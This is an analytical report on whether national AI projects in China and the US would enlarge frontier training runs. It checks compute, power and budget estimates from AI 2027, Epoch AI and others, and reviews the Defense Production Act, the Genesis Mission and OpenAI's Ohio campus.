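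At first the companies share only ideas because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they also share models and divide tasks among their data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the collective's share of China's AI compute at almost 50% in mid-2026. The state sends more than 80% of new chips to Tianwan, which has 2 million H100e by February 2027 and 5 million by August. DeepCent then uses 75% of the country's compute, 60% at Tianwan and 15% elsewhere. The remaining quarter stays outside DeepCent because many chips run ordinary internet services or sit in small clusters that are hard to secure.

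The scenario does not give DeepCent's share before the merger, but Dean's figures allow an estimate. At the end of 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together owned 9% of the world's AI compute, while China used 14%. If the four companies were equal in size, each had about 16% of the Chinese total. A collective with 50% of that total would have 3.1 times as much as any one of them, and one with 75% would have 4.7 times as much. If the largest company had twice an equal share, the multiples relative to it would be half as large.

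These gains are large for China, but they do not affect the size of the world's largest run. In August 2027 China has 10% of the world's compute, and OpenBrain, the leading American company in the scenario, has 20%. Even with three quarters of China's chips, DeepCent has well under half as much compute as OpenBrain. A state with few chips can catch up with the leader by pooling them only if the leader also has few.

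Chips also hold the project back. The Tianwan site opens with enough electricity for the world's largest single cluster, but it won't have enough chips to fill it for at least a year. Mixing chip types slows training too, until a stolen American model solves most of the problem in about a month. A real project could not count on such a quick fix, and a pooled cluster that ran at 30% utilization instead of 40% would lose a quarter of its gain.

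Forecasters disagree about whether China's share will stay near 12%. Anthropic argues that American export controls have been very successful at limiting China's supply, which suggests a lower share, although the company competes with Chinese developers and wants the controls to continue. In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with slower AI progress, China takes a narrow lead because having more robots helps it produce more computing power. That lead comes from many years of manufacturing, and pooling contributes little to it.

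### The US consolidates under emergency powers

The US government moves more slowly in *AI 2027*. The Defense Department signs contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. When officials raise nationalization in February 2027, the President's advisers warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he holds off. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, describes OpenBrain's resulting relationship with the government as something like a defence contractor's.

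In AI 2027, the White House has a contingency plan by August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's competitors and give them to OpenBrain. It carries out a version of this plan in only one of the two endings. In that ending, the President shuts down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies in November and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%.

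50% ÷ 20% = 2.5x

This equals nine months of growth at the 3.4x annual rate Dean projects for the leader. The US has 70% of the world's compute, so pooling all of it would give 3.5x. AI 2027 leaves out the other 20% because it is scattered among small clusters, runs critical services or is too hard to secure.

| Episode | Largest developer before | Project after | Multiplier for that country | Effect on the world's largest run |
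|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, mid-2026 | about 16% of China's compute | 50% | about 3.1x | none |
| China, August 2027 | about 16% of China's compute | 75% | about 4.7x | none |
| US, November 2027 | 20% of world compute | 50% | 2.5x | up to 2.5x |

The American multiplier is smaller because OpenBrain is already so large. If the five largest real developers had merged at the end of 2025, they would have held at most about half of the world's working chips, and 3.5 times as many as OpenAI had alone. Epoch AI's estimate for a US national project is higher, at four to five times.

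The 2.5x applies to OpenBrain's total compute, and its training runs may grow by less. Dean projects that the fraction of compute used for training will fall from 40% in 2026 to 20% by the end of 2027. If a project gained 2.5 times the compute but halved that fraction, its training run would grow only 1.25x. In this ending, the consolidation happens because OpenBrain has just abandoned its best model as unsafe and gone back to an older one, so it needs its competitors' chips to stay ahead of China while its researchers work on safety. There is no consolidation in the other ending, where the US races ahead.

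The competitors' leaders are also unusually cooperative. They accept token payments and do not sue, in return for positions in the merged company. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the leaders resist. The 2.5x is a one-time gain from existing chips, and the threat of seizure could slow later growth in the number of chips, because companies would have less reason to build data centres they might lose for a token payment.

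### How the numbers compare with late 2026

Notes added to the online version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* since publication concern when AI will reach certain abilities and do not change the compute forecast. In July 2025, the team pushed back its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by about a year and a half. In November, it added that 2027 had been the most likely single year for AGI, while the authors' medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team's next major publication is a set of recommendations, not another prediction. Dean's compute figures from April 2025 can therefore be compared directly with what happened.

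| Quantity | Dean or *AI 2027* | Outcome or current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 53 million sold |
| Leader's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's average compute, 2026 | 4 million H100e | about 3.5 million (OpenAI) |
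| Leader's power, 2026 | 6 GW | 5 to 6 GW (OpenAI) |
| World AI power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 (Grok 4, largest public estimate) |

Most of these forecasts are very close. Dean underestimated world power demand because he expected each H100e to need only 750 watts in 2025, including cooling. The stock also grew faster than he projected. His forecast of the leader's compute in 2026 was slightly too high.

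Aschenbrenner's rougher figures have also held up well so far. If SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 grows as expected, the largest single data centre should have the equivalent of about 750,000 H100s by the end of 2026, compared with the million in his table. AI spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, a level he expected in 2027. Suppliers should ship the equivalent of about 33 million H100s in 2026, which fits his "tens of millions". The first three rows of his cluster table describe what companies did without a government project, so state involvement could make a difference only to the last two, which have yet to come true.

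### The fraction that goes into one run

The training run is the one large miss in Dean's forecast. Agent-1 uses 4e27 FLOP, eight times the training compute of Grok 4. Larger undisclosed runs may explain some of that gap. If the largest run had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would have reached about 1.3e27 FLOP by February 2026, only a third of Dean's figure.

The world's stock and the leader's share cannot explain the difference. For the Agent-1 period, Dean's 18 million H100e and 9% share give the leader 1.6 million H100e, and OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The remaining term is the 40% that goes to training. At the 5 to 11% that company accounts suggest for final runs, the same chain gives a much smaller Agent-1:

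4e27 × 5% ÷ 40% ≈ 5e26 FLOP

4e27 × 11% ÷ 40% ≈ 1.1e27 FLOP

The lower result matches Grok 4, and the upper is near informal estimates for the largest models of 2026. The same correction reduces Agent-2's training compute from 2e28 FLOP to between 3e27 and 6e27 FLOP, within the range of the company baseline for the end of 2026.

Dean estimates that OpenAI had 2.5e27 FLOP available in 2024 and used about 3e26 of it, or 12%, for its largest pre-training run (the main phase of learning from text and other data). The rest of the 40% he allots to training went to other attempts and later phases of training. From Agent-0 onwards, however, he assigns the whole training budget to a single model. He also allots only 4% of the company's 2024 compute to research experiments, which is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's findings for the same year. Dean rated his estimates of chip production and distribution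 "uncertain but informed", but called his breakdown of how a company uses its compute a best guess.

Aschenbrenner avoids the problem by forecasting the size of the training cluster directly, but he does not specify what share of a company's compute the cluster represents. He notes that in 2024 Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s, or 13%, in its largest training clusters.

The fraction of compute that goes into one run affects these forecasts more than government involvement does. A company that raised this fraction from 10% to 40% would make its largest run four times as big with the chips it already has. That is a larger increase than OpenBrain gets by absorbing the compute of five competitors. Forecasts of a national project therefore need to include both how many chips the government could bring together and how much of the pooled compute it would commit to one model.

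## Epoch AI's estimate for a US national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and wanted the Pentagon to have a role in the project. It proposed no specific investments.

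In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run as large as 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, the size that Epoch AI had earlier considered feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest known run at the time. They did not recommend a project or predict that one would happen.

Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project, that private developers' computing goes into it, and that investment in compute reaches the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. In today's economy, that share is $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They take political support for granted and look mainly at physical limits. Their calculation also assumes that all the project's chips train a single model for 100 days, which matters more than the size of the budget.

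### From $244 billion a year to a training run

Berg and Ho assume that the project spends 0.8% of GDP a year, the Apollo figure, for three years. They assume that 80% of the budget goes to hardware, which delivers 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar in the first year and improves by 30% in each later year. At the 0.55% of GDP that Carey's figures give for NASA's peak, the budget would be $168 billion a year.

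1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99

$244 billion × 3.99 × 0.8 × 2.2e10 ≈ 1.7e22 FLOP/s, or 17 million H100e

1.7e22 × 2 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The factor of 2 in the last line accounts for training with 8-bit numbers, and the 0.4 is utilization. The calculation is correct, but 1.2e29 FLOP is about 5,700 times the compute of GPT-4, not the 10,000 times Epoch AI gives at this point.

The estimate makes a generous assumption about timing. Chips bought in the final year provide 42% of the computing speed, but a 100-day run that ends on December 31, 2027 has to start in late September. If half of that year's chips arrive too late, the run shrinks to about 9e28 FLOP. The assumption about chip improvement is cautious, since the same budget would give 1.4e29 FLOP at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has since estimated.

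### From Nvidia's sales to a training run

The other calculation contains no public money. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware in the US in mid-2025 at $99 billion, based on Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024, the US share of the world's AI compute and a four-year write-off. They then extrapolate purchases averaging $230 billion a year. Together these come to 27 million H100e, which they say could do about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. With the same 8-bit speed and utilization as before, the result is lower:

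27,000,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

Reaching 3e29 FLOP would take 64% utilization or a run of about 160 days. The corrected calculation gives almost exactly the headline figure of 2e29, so that figure still holds. Berg and Ho also write that a data centre of the scale expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times as large as Aschenbrenner estimated, which is too high. Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster could do 3.5e28 FLOP in 100 days, so the corrected run is only about five times as large, and 8-bit training accounts for a factor of two of that.

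The two calculations support each other less than they seem to, because both assume almost the same annual spending. They also differ in how much computing power that spending buys. Their results are 10 million H100e apart, and the $99 billion of existing hardware explains only about 2 million of that gap. A more optimistic view of future chips presumably explains most of the rest.

### The power figure

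Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, slightly more than the world's largest nuclear plant can produce. They assume that a server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, that cooling and other losses add 10%, that chips become 40% more efficient each year, and that utilization is 0.4. Without the last two assumptions, the fleet would need 38 GW:

10,200 watts ÷ 8 × 1.1 ≈ 1,400 watts per H100

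27,000,000 × 1,400 watts ≈ 38 GW

The 38 GW figure is 5.1 times the 7.4 GW figure. If better chips explained the whole difference, the average chip in the fleet would have to be almost five years more advanced than the H100, which is too much for a fleet whose purchases end in 2027. If Berg and Ho first multiplied 38 GW by 0.4, the average chip would have to be only about two years more advanced. They therefore appear to have assumed that a chip at 40% utilization draws 40% of its rated power.

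But a chip that is waiting for data still draws a lot of power. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s while it trained an image classifier and a language model. It drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, only 18% below the manufacturer's rating. Average draw is harder to predict. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) found that estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27 to 37%. Even a 37% cut is much smaller than the 60% cut that Berg and Ho's factor implies.

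Without that factor, the project needs 18.5 GW, more than three times New York City's average consumption. Using the highest draw that Latif and colleagues measured lowers this to about 15 GW. Epoch AI elsewhere uses sources that put the peak overhead for cooling and other losses at 35 to 44%, and adds 14% for networking and other equipment outside the servers. With these more realistic overheads, an H100 needs about 1,700 watts and the project about 22 GW.

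Other estimates of power per H100e also point to a figure well above 7.4 GW.

| Basis | Watts per H100e | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the 0.4 | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| Dean, world stock at the end of 2027 | 620 | 17 GW |
| Dean, Nvidia's Rubin chips only | 550 | 15 GW |
| World stock, January 2026 | about 670 | 18 GW |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,090 | 29 GW |

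Dean expected the average for each year's chips to fall from 1,300 watts in 2023 to 550 in 2027. The published figure is half the 2027 average, so it would require chips twice as efficient as Rubin, the most advanced generation in Dean's projection. The January 2026 row comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), which gives the world's power demand as "over" 10 GW. OpenAI's figure is high because more than half its chips were from the H100 generation. A fleet bought mostly in 2026 and 2027 would be more efficient.

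### Gas plants and the Defense Production Act

Berg and Ho considered a single giant site because it is the hardest case for electricity. Power plants above 3 GW have taken about five years to build, far longer than a data centre. Berg and Ho therefore proposed taking the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that developers already planned for 2027 and concentrating it in one place. They estimated the cost at about $8 billion.

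At 18.5 GW, the cost would rise to $20 billion, still under 3% of a three-year Apollo-sized budget. The difficulty is the number of plants, since the planned gas capacity covers less than half of 18.5 GW. That capacity would not have been enough even for a 7.4 GW site without a grid connection. The IEA estimates that such a site needs 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses, which would be 9.6 to 12.6 GW.

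Berg and Ho also suggested expanding a site already under way, in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and taking power from nearby plants. Abilene's planned 3.4 GW and the three Texan plants they list add up to 9.2 GW. Homer City's planned 4.5 GW and two nearby plants add up to 8.2 GW. Either total covers the published requirement of 7.4 GW, but only about half of the corrected 18.5 GW. They thought local people would hardly notice, because bringing either site up to 7.4 GW would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. Bringing it up to 18.5 GW would take about 10% of Texas's capacity or 29% of Pennsylvania's.

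Both plans rely on the Defense Production Act. Its Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Title III lets the government pay for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Berg and Ho would use the act to put the project's orders first, much as the Manhattan Project used its AAA priority rating.

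Epoch AI adds that the Defense Production Act allows the government to requisition the means of generating electricity. Congress let that authority expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. This undermines the plan to take over neighbouring power plants, and the plan in *AI 2027* to take data centres from OpenBrain's competitors under the same law. The government could still demand priority as a customer. Congress has designated energy as a strategic and critical material under Title I of the act, according to a witness statement to the House Financial Services Committee (2025).

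A priority order moves one buyer up the queue for turbines but does not increase the number being made. Because turbines take about five years to arrive, the project would get its power by delaying someone else's, quite possibly another AI data centre's. This can make the largest training run bigger, but it adds little to total AI computing. Title III can add factories, but they are unlikely to be ready in time for 2027.

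The Trump administration has since applied the act to energy, which provides some evidence of how it works in practice. In March 2026 it gave the Department of Energy authority under Title I, and in April the President issued findings that open Title III to grid equipment, gas, coal, oil and large energy projects. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) concludes that industry cannot provide large energy infrastructure in time because of "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers". *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that in September the President let the two departments use some of these powers independently.

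Funding has been more limited than legal authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* identified only what remained of a $1 billion appropriation and funds that Congress had not yet approved. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, but has earmarked more than half of that for chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions. Since 2020, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the Defense Production Act, less than the gas plants for this one project would cost.

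The spending so far has not gone to power plants for AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* announces up to $500 million for 13 coal plants and coal export facilities. The department's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) is more relevant to AI, because Northern Virginia is one place where planned data centres need more power than the grid can supply.

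The act's future is also uncertain. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and a stopgap law keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A House bill would extend it to 2031 but limit priority orders to declared emergencies. The energy emergency that President Trump declared in January 2025 would probably meet that condition. Congress renews the act for a few months at a time, which gives too little certainty to a manufacturer deciding whether to build a turbine factory.

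The case for a single campus therefore fails. The largest data centre in March 2026 had 690,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site will have 27 million in the spring of 2029. But a project can avoid most of the power problem by leaving the chips in existing data centres, which already have electricity. Based on OpenAI's plans and its estimate for Anthropic, the two companies will together have about 20 GW at the end of 2027. A run spread over many sites could use that power if the connections between the sites were good enough.

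### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho claim that the project would put training compute about two years ahead of where it would otherwise be. The largest known training run as of July 2025 used 4e26 FLOP, and they assume that without a project the compute used in the largest run would grow about 4x a year.

2e29 ÷ 4e26 = 500

ln 500 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 4.5 years

On that trend, companies would reach 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2029, two years after the project. If the trend is 5x a year, they would reach it in May 2029, 1.4 years after the project.

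Two years of growth at 4x a year is a factor of 16. Berg and Ho attribute a factor of four to five to pooling, equivalent to 1.0 to 1.2 years of growth. This assumes that the project would devote the same fraction of its compute to its largest run as a company does. The remaining factor of three to four must come from something else.

Nearly half of the acceleration that Epoch AI claims for a national project, measured in years, is not an effect of public action. Public money cannot explain this part, because $244 billion a year is about what Epoch AI expected companies to spend anyway. It likely comes from putting every chip into a single run and from using 8-bit numbers, which can contribute up to a factor of two. A company could do both without government involvement.

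If the project instead divided its computing as OpenAI has in the past, its largest run might use 9 to 20% of the chips for 100 days. With 27 million H100e, that would be 1.7e28 to 3.8e28 FLOP, at most a fifth of the headline figure. A government might well put a larger share into one run, since a single national project doesn't need to release several competing models, but it would still need computing for experiments.

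### Recalculating the gain from pooling

More than a year after Berg and Ho wrote, Epoch AI published estimates for the five largest American developers that can be used to check the factor of four to five directly. At the end of 2025, the five together had 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI alone (6.1 million H100e against 1.74 million).

ln 3.5 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.9 years

Pooling therefore helps slightly less than Berg and Ho thought, but their claim of about a year still holds. The result depends on who joins and which estimates are right.

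| Chips in the pool | Multiple of the largest developer's chips | Years gained at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI | 1.9x | 0.5 |
| All five, if Google DeepMind is at the top of its range | 2.8x | 0.7 |
| All five, central estimates | 3.5x | 0.9 |
| All five, if OpenAI is at the bottom of its range | 3.6x | 0.9 |
| All working AI chips in the US | 4.8x to 6.4x | 1.1 to 1.3 |

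The last row assumes that the US has 70% of the world's working chips, as in *AI 2027*. Berg and Ho discuss consolidating most US compute, so their estimate of four to five times falls between the figures for the five developers and the whole country. Taking the rest for one training run would be hard to justify, because many of those chips handle advertising, recommendations and other companies' cloud services.

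The first row shows what would happen if different kinds of chip could not work on the same run. Google DeepMind trains on Google's own chips, and Anthropic uses many of Google's and Amazon's. Software written for one design needs a lot of work before it runs well on another. A project could still use the other chips for separate tasks, such as generating training data or running experiments, but the largest run would grow by less than the pool.

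### War, prices and test runs

Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project. The same war could cut off the supply of chips from TSMC. In their budget calculation, losing the third year's purchases reduces the run from 1.2e29 to 6.8e28 FLOP. A cutoff would affect pooling less, because a government can combine chips already in American data centres. But those chips would become much more valuable, and the armed forces and the rest of the economy would want them too. However, Berg and Ho add that a war might also make the government push the project harder.

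Epoch AI's estimate doesn't account for the effect of the project's own purchases on prices. If chips cost 30% more, roughly the rise in hourly chip rents in 2026, the same budget trains a model with 9.1e28 FLOP instead of 1.2e29. The real effect could be larger, because memory is so scarce that a new buyer with $244 billion a year to spend could get chips quickly only by paying other customers to give up theirs.

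Test runs may be the most serious problem for the 2027 date. Berg and Ho point out that the derisking runs before a large run take time whatever the budget, and they mention that GPT-4.5's training took longer and needed far more work than OpenAI expected. Going from 4e26 to 2e29 FLOP is a 500-fold increase. Suppose the project scaled up in tenfold steps, first doing test runs of 4e27 and 4e28 FLOP that each lasted 100 days, with no pause between runs. The final run would have to begin in late September 2027 to finish by the end of the year, so the first test would have to begin in early March. No such project exists in December 2026, so the end of 2027 is unrealistic unless companies' own runs replace the tests.

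The estimate also leaves out limits other than chips and power. A national project training a model at 2e29 FLOP would run short of public web text, just as a company would.

### Private investment has overtaken the budget

If the government had added $244 billion a year to the $230 billion that Berg and Ho expected from companies, and suppliers had been able to meet the demand, spending would have roughly doubled. A doubling equals six months of growth at 4x a year.

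Company spending has since grown far beyond that. The five largest US technology companies expect about $760 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, and Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion a year. Against those totals, $244 billion adds 32% or 24%:

ln 1.32 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.20 years

ln 1.24 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.16 years

The gain is now about two months, even if all public money adds to company spending rather than replacing it and prices stay the same. A Manhattan-sized budget of $122 billion would add about half as much. To double spending again, the government would have to spend 2.5 to 3.3% of GDP each year, three to four times the Apollo program's peak share.

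A budget of $244 billion is 1.6 times the average capital expenditure of the five companies, so it could still make the government the largest buyer of AI chips. But because supply is so tight, most of those chips would come from other developers. Buying them would be another way of pooling, so the pooling multiplier already includes the gain.

Growth in private computing has also made Berg and Ho's chip total look low. If the five developers' stock of 6.1 million H100e grows only as fast as the world's, it will reach 27 million around July 2027 and 33 million by late September. That many H100e, used together for 100 days, could do 2.3e29 FLOP without any public purchases.

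This would require the government to take control of all five companies' chips and stop almost all other work on them. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people. At their August 2026 revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would together lose about $29 billion in 100 days, and researchers at all five developers would have no computing power for experiments.

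## What the US government has contributed: the Genesis Mission and the Ohio campus

The US government has not started a national project like the one Berg and Ho described, but two of its efforts resemble parts of it. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, puts public money and government supercomputers into AI for science. It pays for computing but has no plan for a frontier model. In Pike County, Ohio, the Department of Energy is leasing land at a former uranium enrichment plant for a private campus that would be the world's largest AI data centre, with OpenAI as its customer. A frontier model could be trained there, but private companies will own and use the campus.

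### A programme for science

The Genesis Mission's aim is quite different from that of the Manhattan Project, to which it was compared at its launch. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department is connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets into one platform for research on energy, basic science and national security. Officials also want to double the productivity of American research and development, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. None of these goals requires the government to train the world's largest model.

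The Department of Energy spread its money over 297 projects in the first year. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 of the larger awards, which total $159 million, or about $13 million each. One team will build a digital replica of a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures, and a third will develop software to run particle accelerators. If a team spent all $13 million on chips at $1.70 per H100e-hour, roughly what OpenAI paid in late 2025, it could do about 1.1e25 FLOP, half the compute used to train GPT-4.

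About 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. The table shows how large a training run each sum could pay for if it all went to one run. The buying column uses Berg and Ho's figures for hardware share and price-performance and assumes a 100-day run. The renting column assumes a price of $1.70 per H100e-hour.

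| Source of money | Amount | Run on purchased chips (FLOP) | Run on rented chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies' commitments | $5 billion | 3.0e26 | 4.2e27 |
| Companies' contributions | $2.5 billion | not applicable | 2.1e27 |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | 7.3e25 | 1.0e27 |
| Senate draft for 2027 | $468 million | 2.8e25 | 4.0e26 |

The agencies' $5 billion could therefore rent enough computing for a run twice as large as the baseline of 2e27 FLOP for late 2026, though in practice the government would struggle to rent that much at short notice. At the $5.70 an hour that Anthropic may be paying for Colossus 1, the same money would buy 1.3e27 FLOP. The Genesis Mission remains away from the frontier because the agencies have committed the money to hundreds of separate research problems, not because the budget is too small. Moving the money to one model would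 mean giving up those projects.

The companies' contributions are also worth less than the table implies, because they include software, engineers' time and access to existing models. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chip designer AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Microsoft's earlier pledge of $60 million consists of $40 million in credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and support, Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

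These contributions move computing from companies to public research, the opposite of what a national project would do. The companies lose very little, as OpenAI's $200 million contribution is 0.4% of what it expects to spend on compute in 2026.

The companies belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Sources differ on its size. Burt put its membership at more than 340 in July 2026, including 157 companies and 142 universities, while FedScoop reports about 40 participating organisations that month and about 70 by November. Members contribute expertise and credits but keep control of their own chips, so the consortium does not do the kind of pooling that gave Berg and Ho's project its largest gain.

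Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft released in November would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The House bill includes support for the mission in its $8.5 billion for the department's Office of Science, according to *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022*.

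The two chambers had not agreed on a final figure by early December 2026. A stopgap law keeps the department at its 2026 funding level until December 11, and Fleischmann expected the energy bill to pass by then, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits its scale. The request and the Senate draft differ by about $730 million, less than OpenAI spends on compute in a week.

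### How far public supercomputers have fallen behind

The government once owned the world's most powerful AI machines, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* documents how it lost that position. Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues searched the web for every large AI system that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each system by hand. They found about 500 systems that used AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the speed of the leading machine at the time. To measure growth at the frontier, they fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

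In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The fastest company machines had grown 2.7x a year and the fastest public ones 1.9x. Companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% to about 80%, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%.

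The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so one missing system could shift the shares noticeably. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are more likely to be private, and the true public share is probably even smaller.

The largest public machine in the dataset is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has 22% of the speed of Colossus, which makes it equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. If the laboratory gave it over to a single training run for 100 days at 40% utilization, it could do

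4.4e19 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.5e26 FLOP

This is more than seven times the compute of GPT-4 but only 30% of Grok 4's. Real utilization might be lower, because peak speed is a poor guide to how well a machine built for scientific simulations would handle months of model training.

Newer public machines should be faster. If the capacity of the largest one grew 1.9x a year after March 2025, it would reach about 135,000 H100e by December 2026 and could do 4.7e26 FLOP in 100 days. The Department of Energy could then match the compute used to train Grok 4, about 17 months after xAI released it, if it stopped all other work on its best machine. On the same trends, the largest public machine would be less than 4% as fast as the largest private one by the middle of 2030.

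El Capitan's one advantage is its price. It cost $600 million, about 9% of the estimated cost of Colossus, and has 22% of the speed. Pilz and colleagues say public buyers often get larger discounts on hardware, although their cost estimates for private systems could be wrong by a factor of three. A discount large enough to explain this difference would more than double what a public budget could buy. But a supplier that has already sold all its memory or chips has little reason to offer one, especially on an order hundreds of times larger than El Capitan's.

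To match the industry in June 2030, the government would need something like the $200 billion, 9 GW machine that Pilz and colleagues project. It would have the speed of 20 million H100s, and in 100 days it could do

2e22 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9e28 FLOP

which is near the top of the company baseline for 2030. So far the industry is ahead of schedule. The projection gave the largest machine 500,000 H100e in June 2026, and the largest data centre had 690,000 three months earlier.

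Buildings would add about $90 billion to the cost of the hardware, for a total of $290 billion. The Senate draft would give the entire Department of Energy $54.2 billion for 2027, including its nuclear weapons work, so a public machine of this size would cost more than five years of the department's budget. The federal government could raise that much, as it did for Apollo, but the Genesis Mission is less than one-fiftieth that size.

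### Who is paying for the Ohio campus

The Department of Energy has played a much larger part in frontier computing by leasing out land. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with the Department of Commerce, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio to redevelop the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium during the Cold War. According to its fact sheet (Department of Energy, 2026), the department is leasing federal land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company. SB Energy will build the data centre and 10 GW of generation, at least 9.2 GW of it gas-fired. It will also pay for faster cleanup of the site and, with AEP Ohio, invest $4.2 billion in new transmission lines.

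Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the US under a trade agreement with the Trump administration, and $33.3 billion of that is for the 9.2 GW of gas plants in Ohio. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick crediting the President's trade policy for the money. Neither that announcement nor the fact sheet names the lender or the terms, so it is unclear how much of the risk the Japanese government will bear. But two governments agreed on where the money would go, so it is the closest thing to public finance in the project.

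In August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for the whole campus, which it says will hold about 8 GW of computing equipment (OpenAI, 2026). Supporting that equipment will take 10 GW of generation (Nvidia, 2026), though some reports give 10 GW as the size of the data centre itself. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, largely through AEP's existing power lines, and the last in 2032. It will start paying for each part only when that part is ready, and the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

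Nvidia is reducing the lenders' risk. It has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in conditional lease and power payments, according to a regulatory filing cited in Axios's *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). It had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW, and Nvidia can extend its support to the other 3.75 GW. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

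Nvidia's guarantee is weaker than its headline figure suggests. If OpenAI walked away, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover any shortfall in the site's value, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. The guarantee applies only to finished data centres, so it doesn't protect lenders on a building that SB Energy never completes. It takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*.

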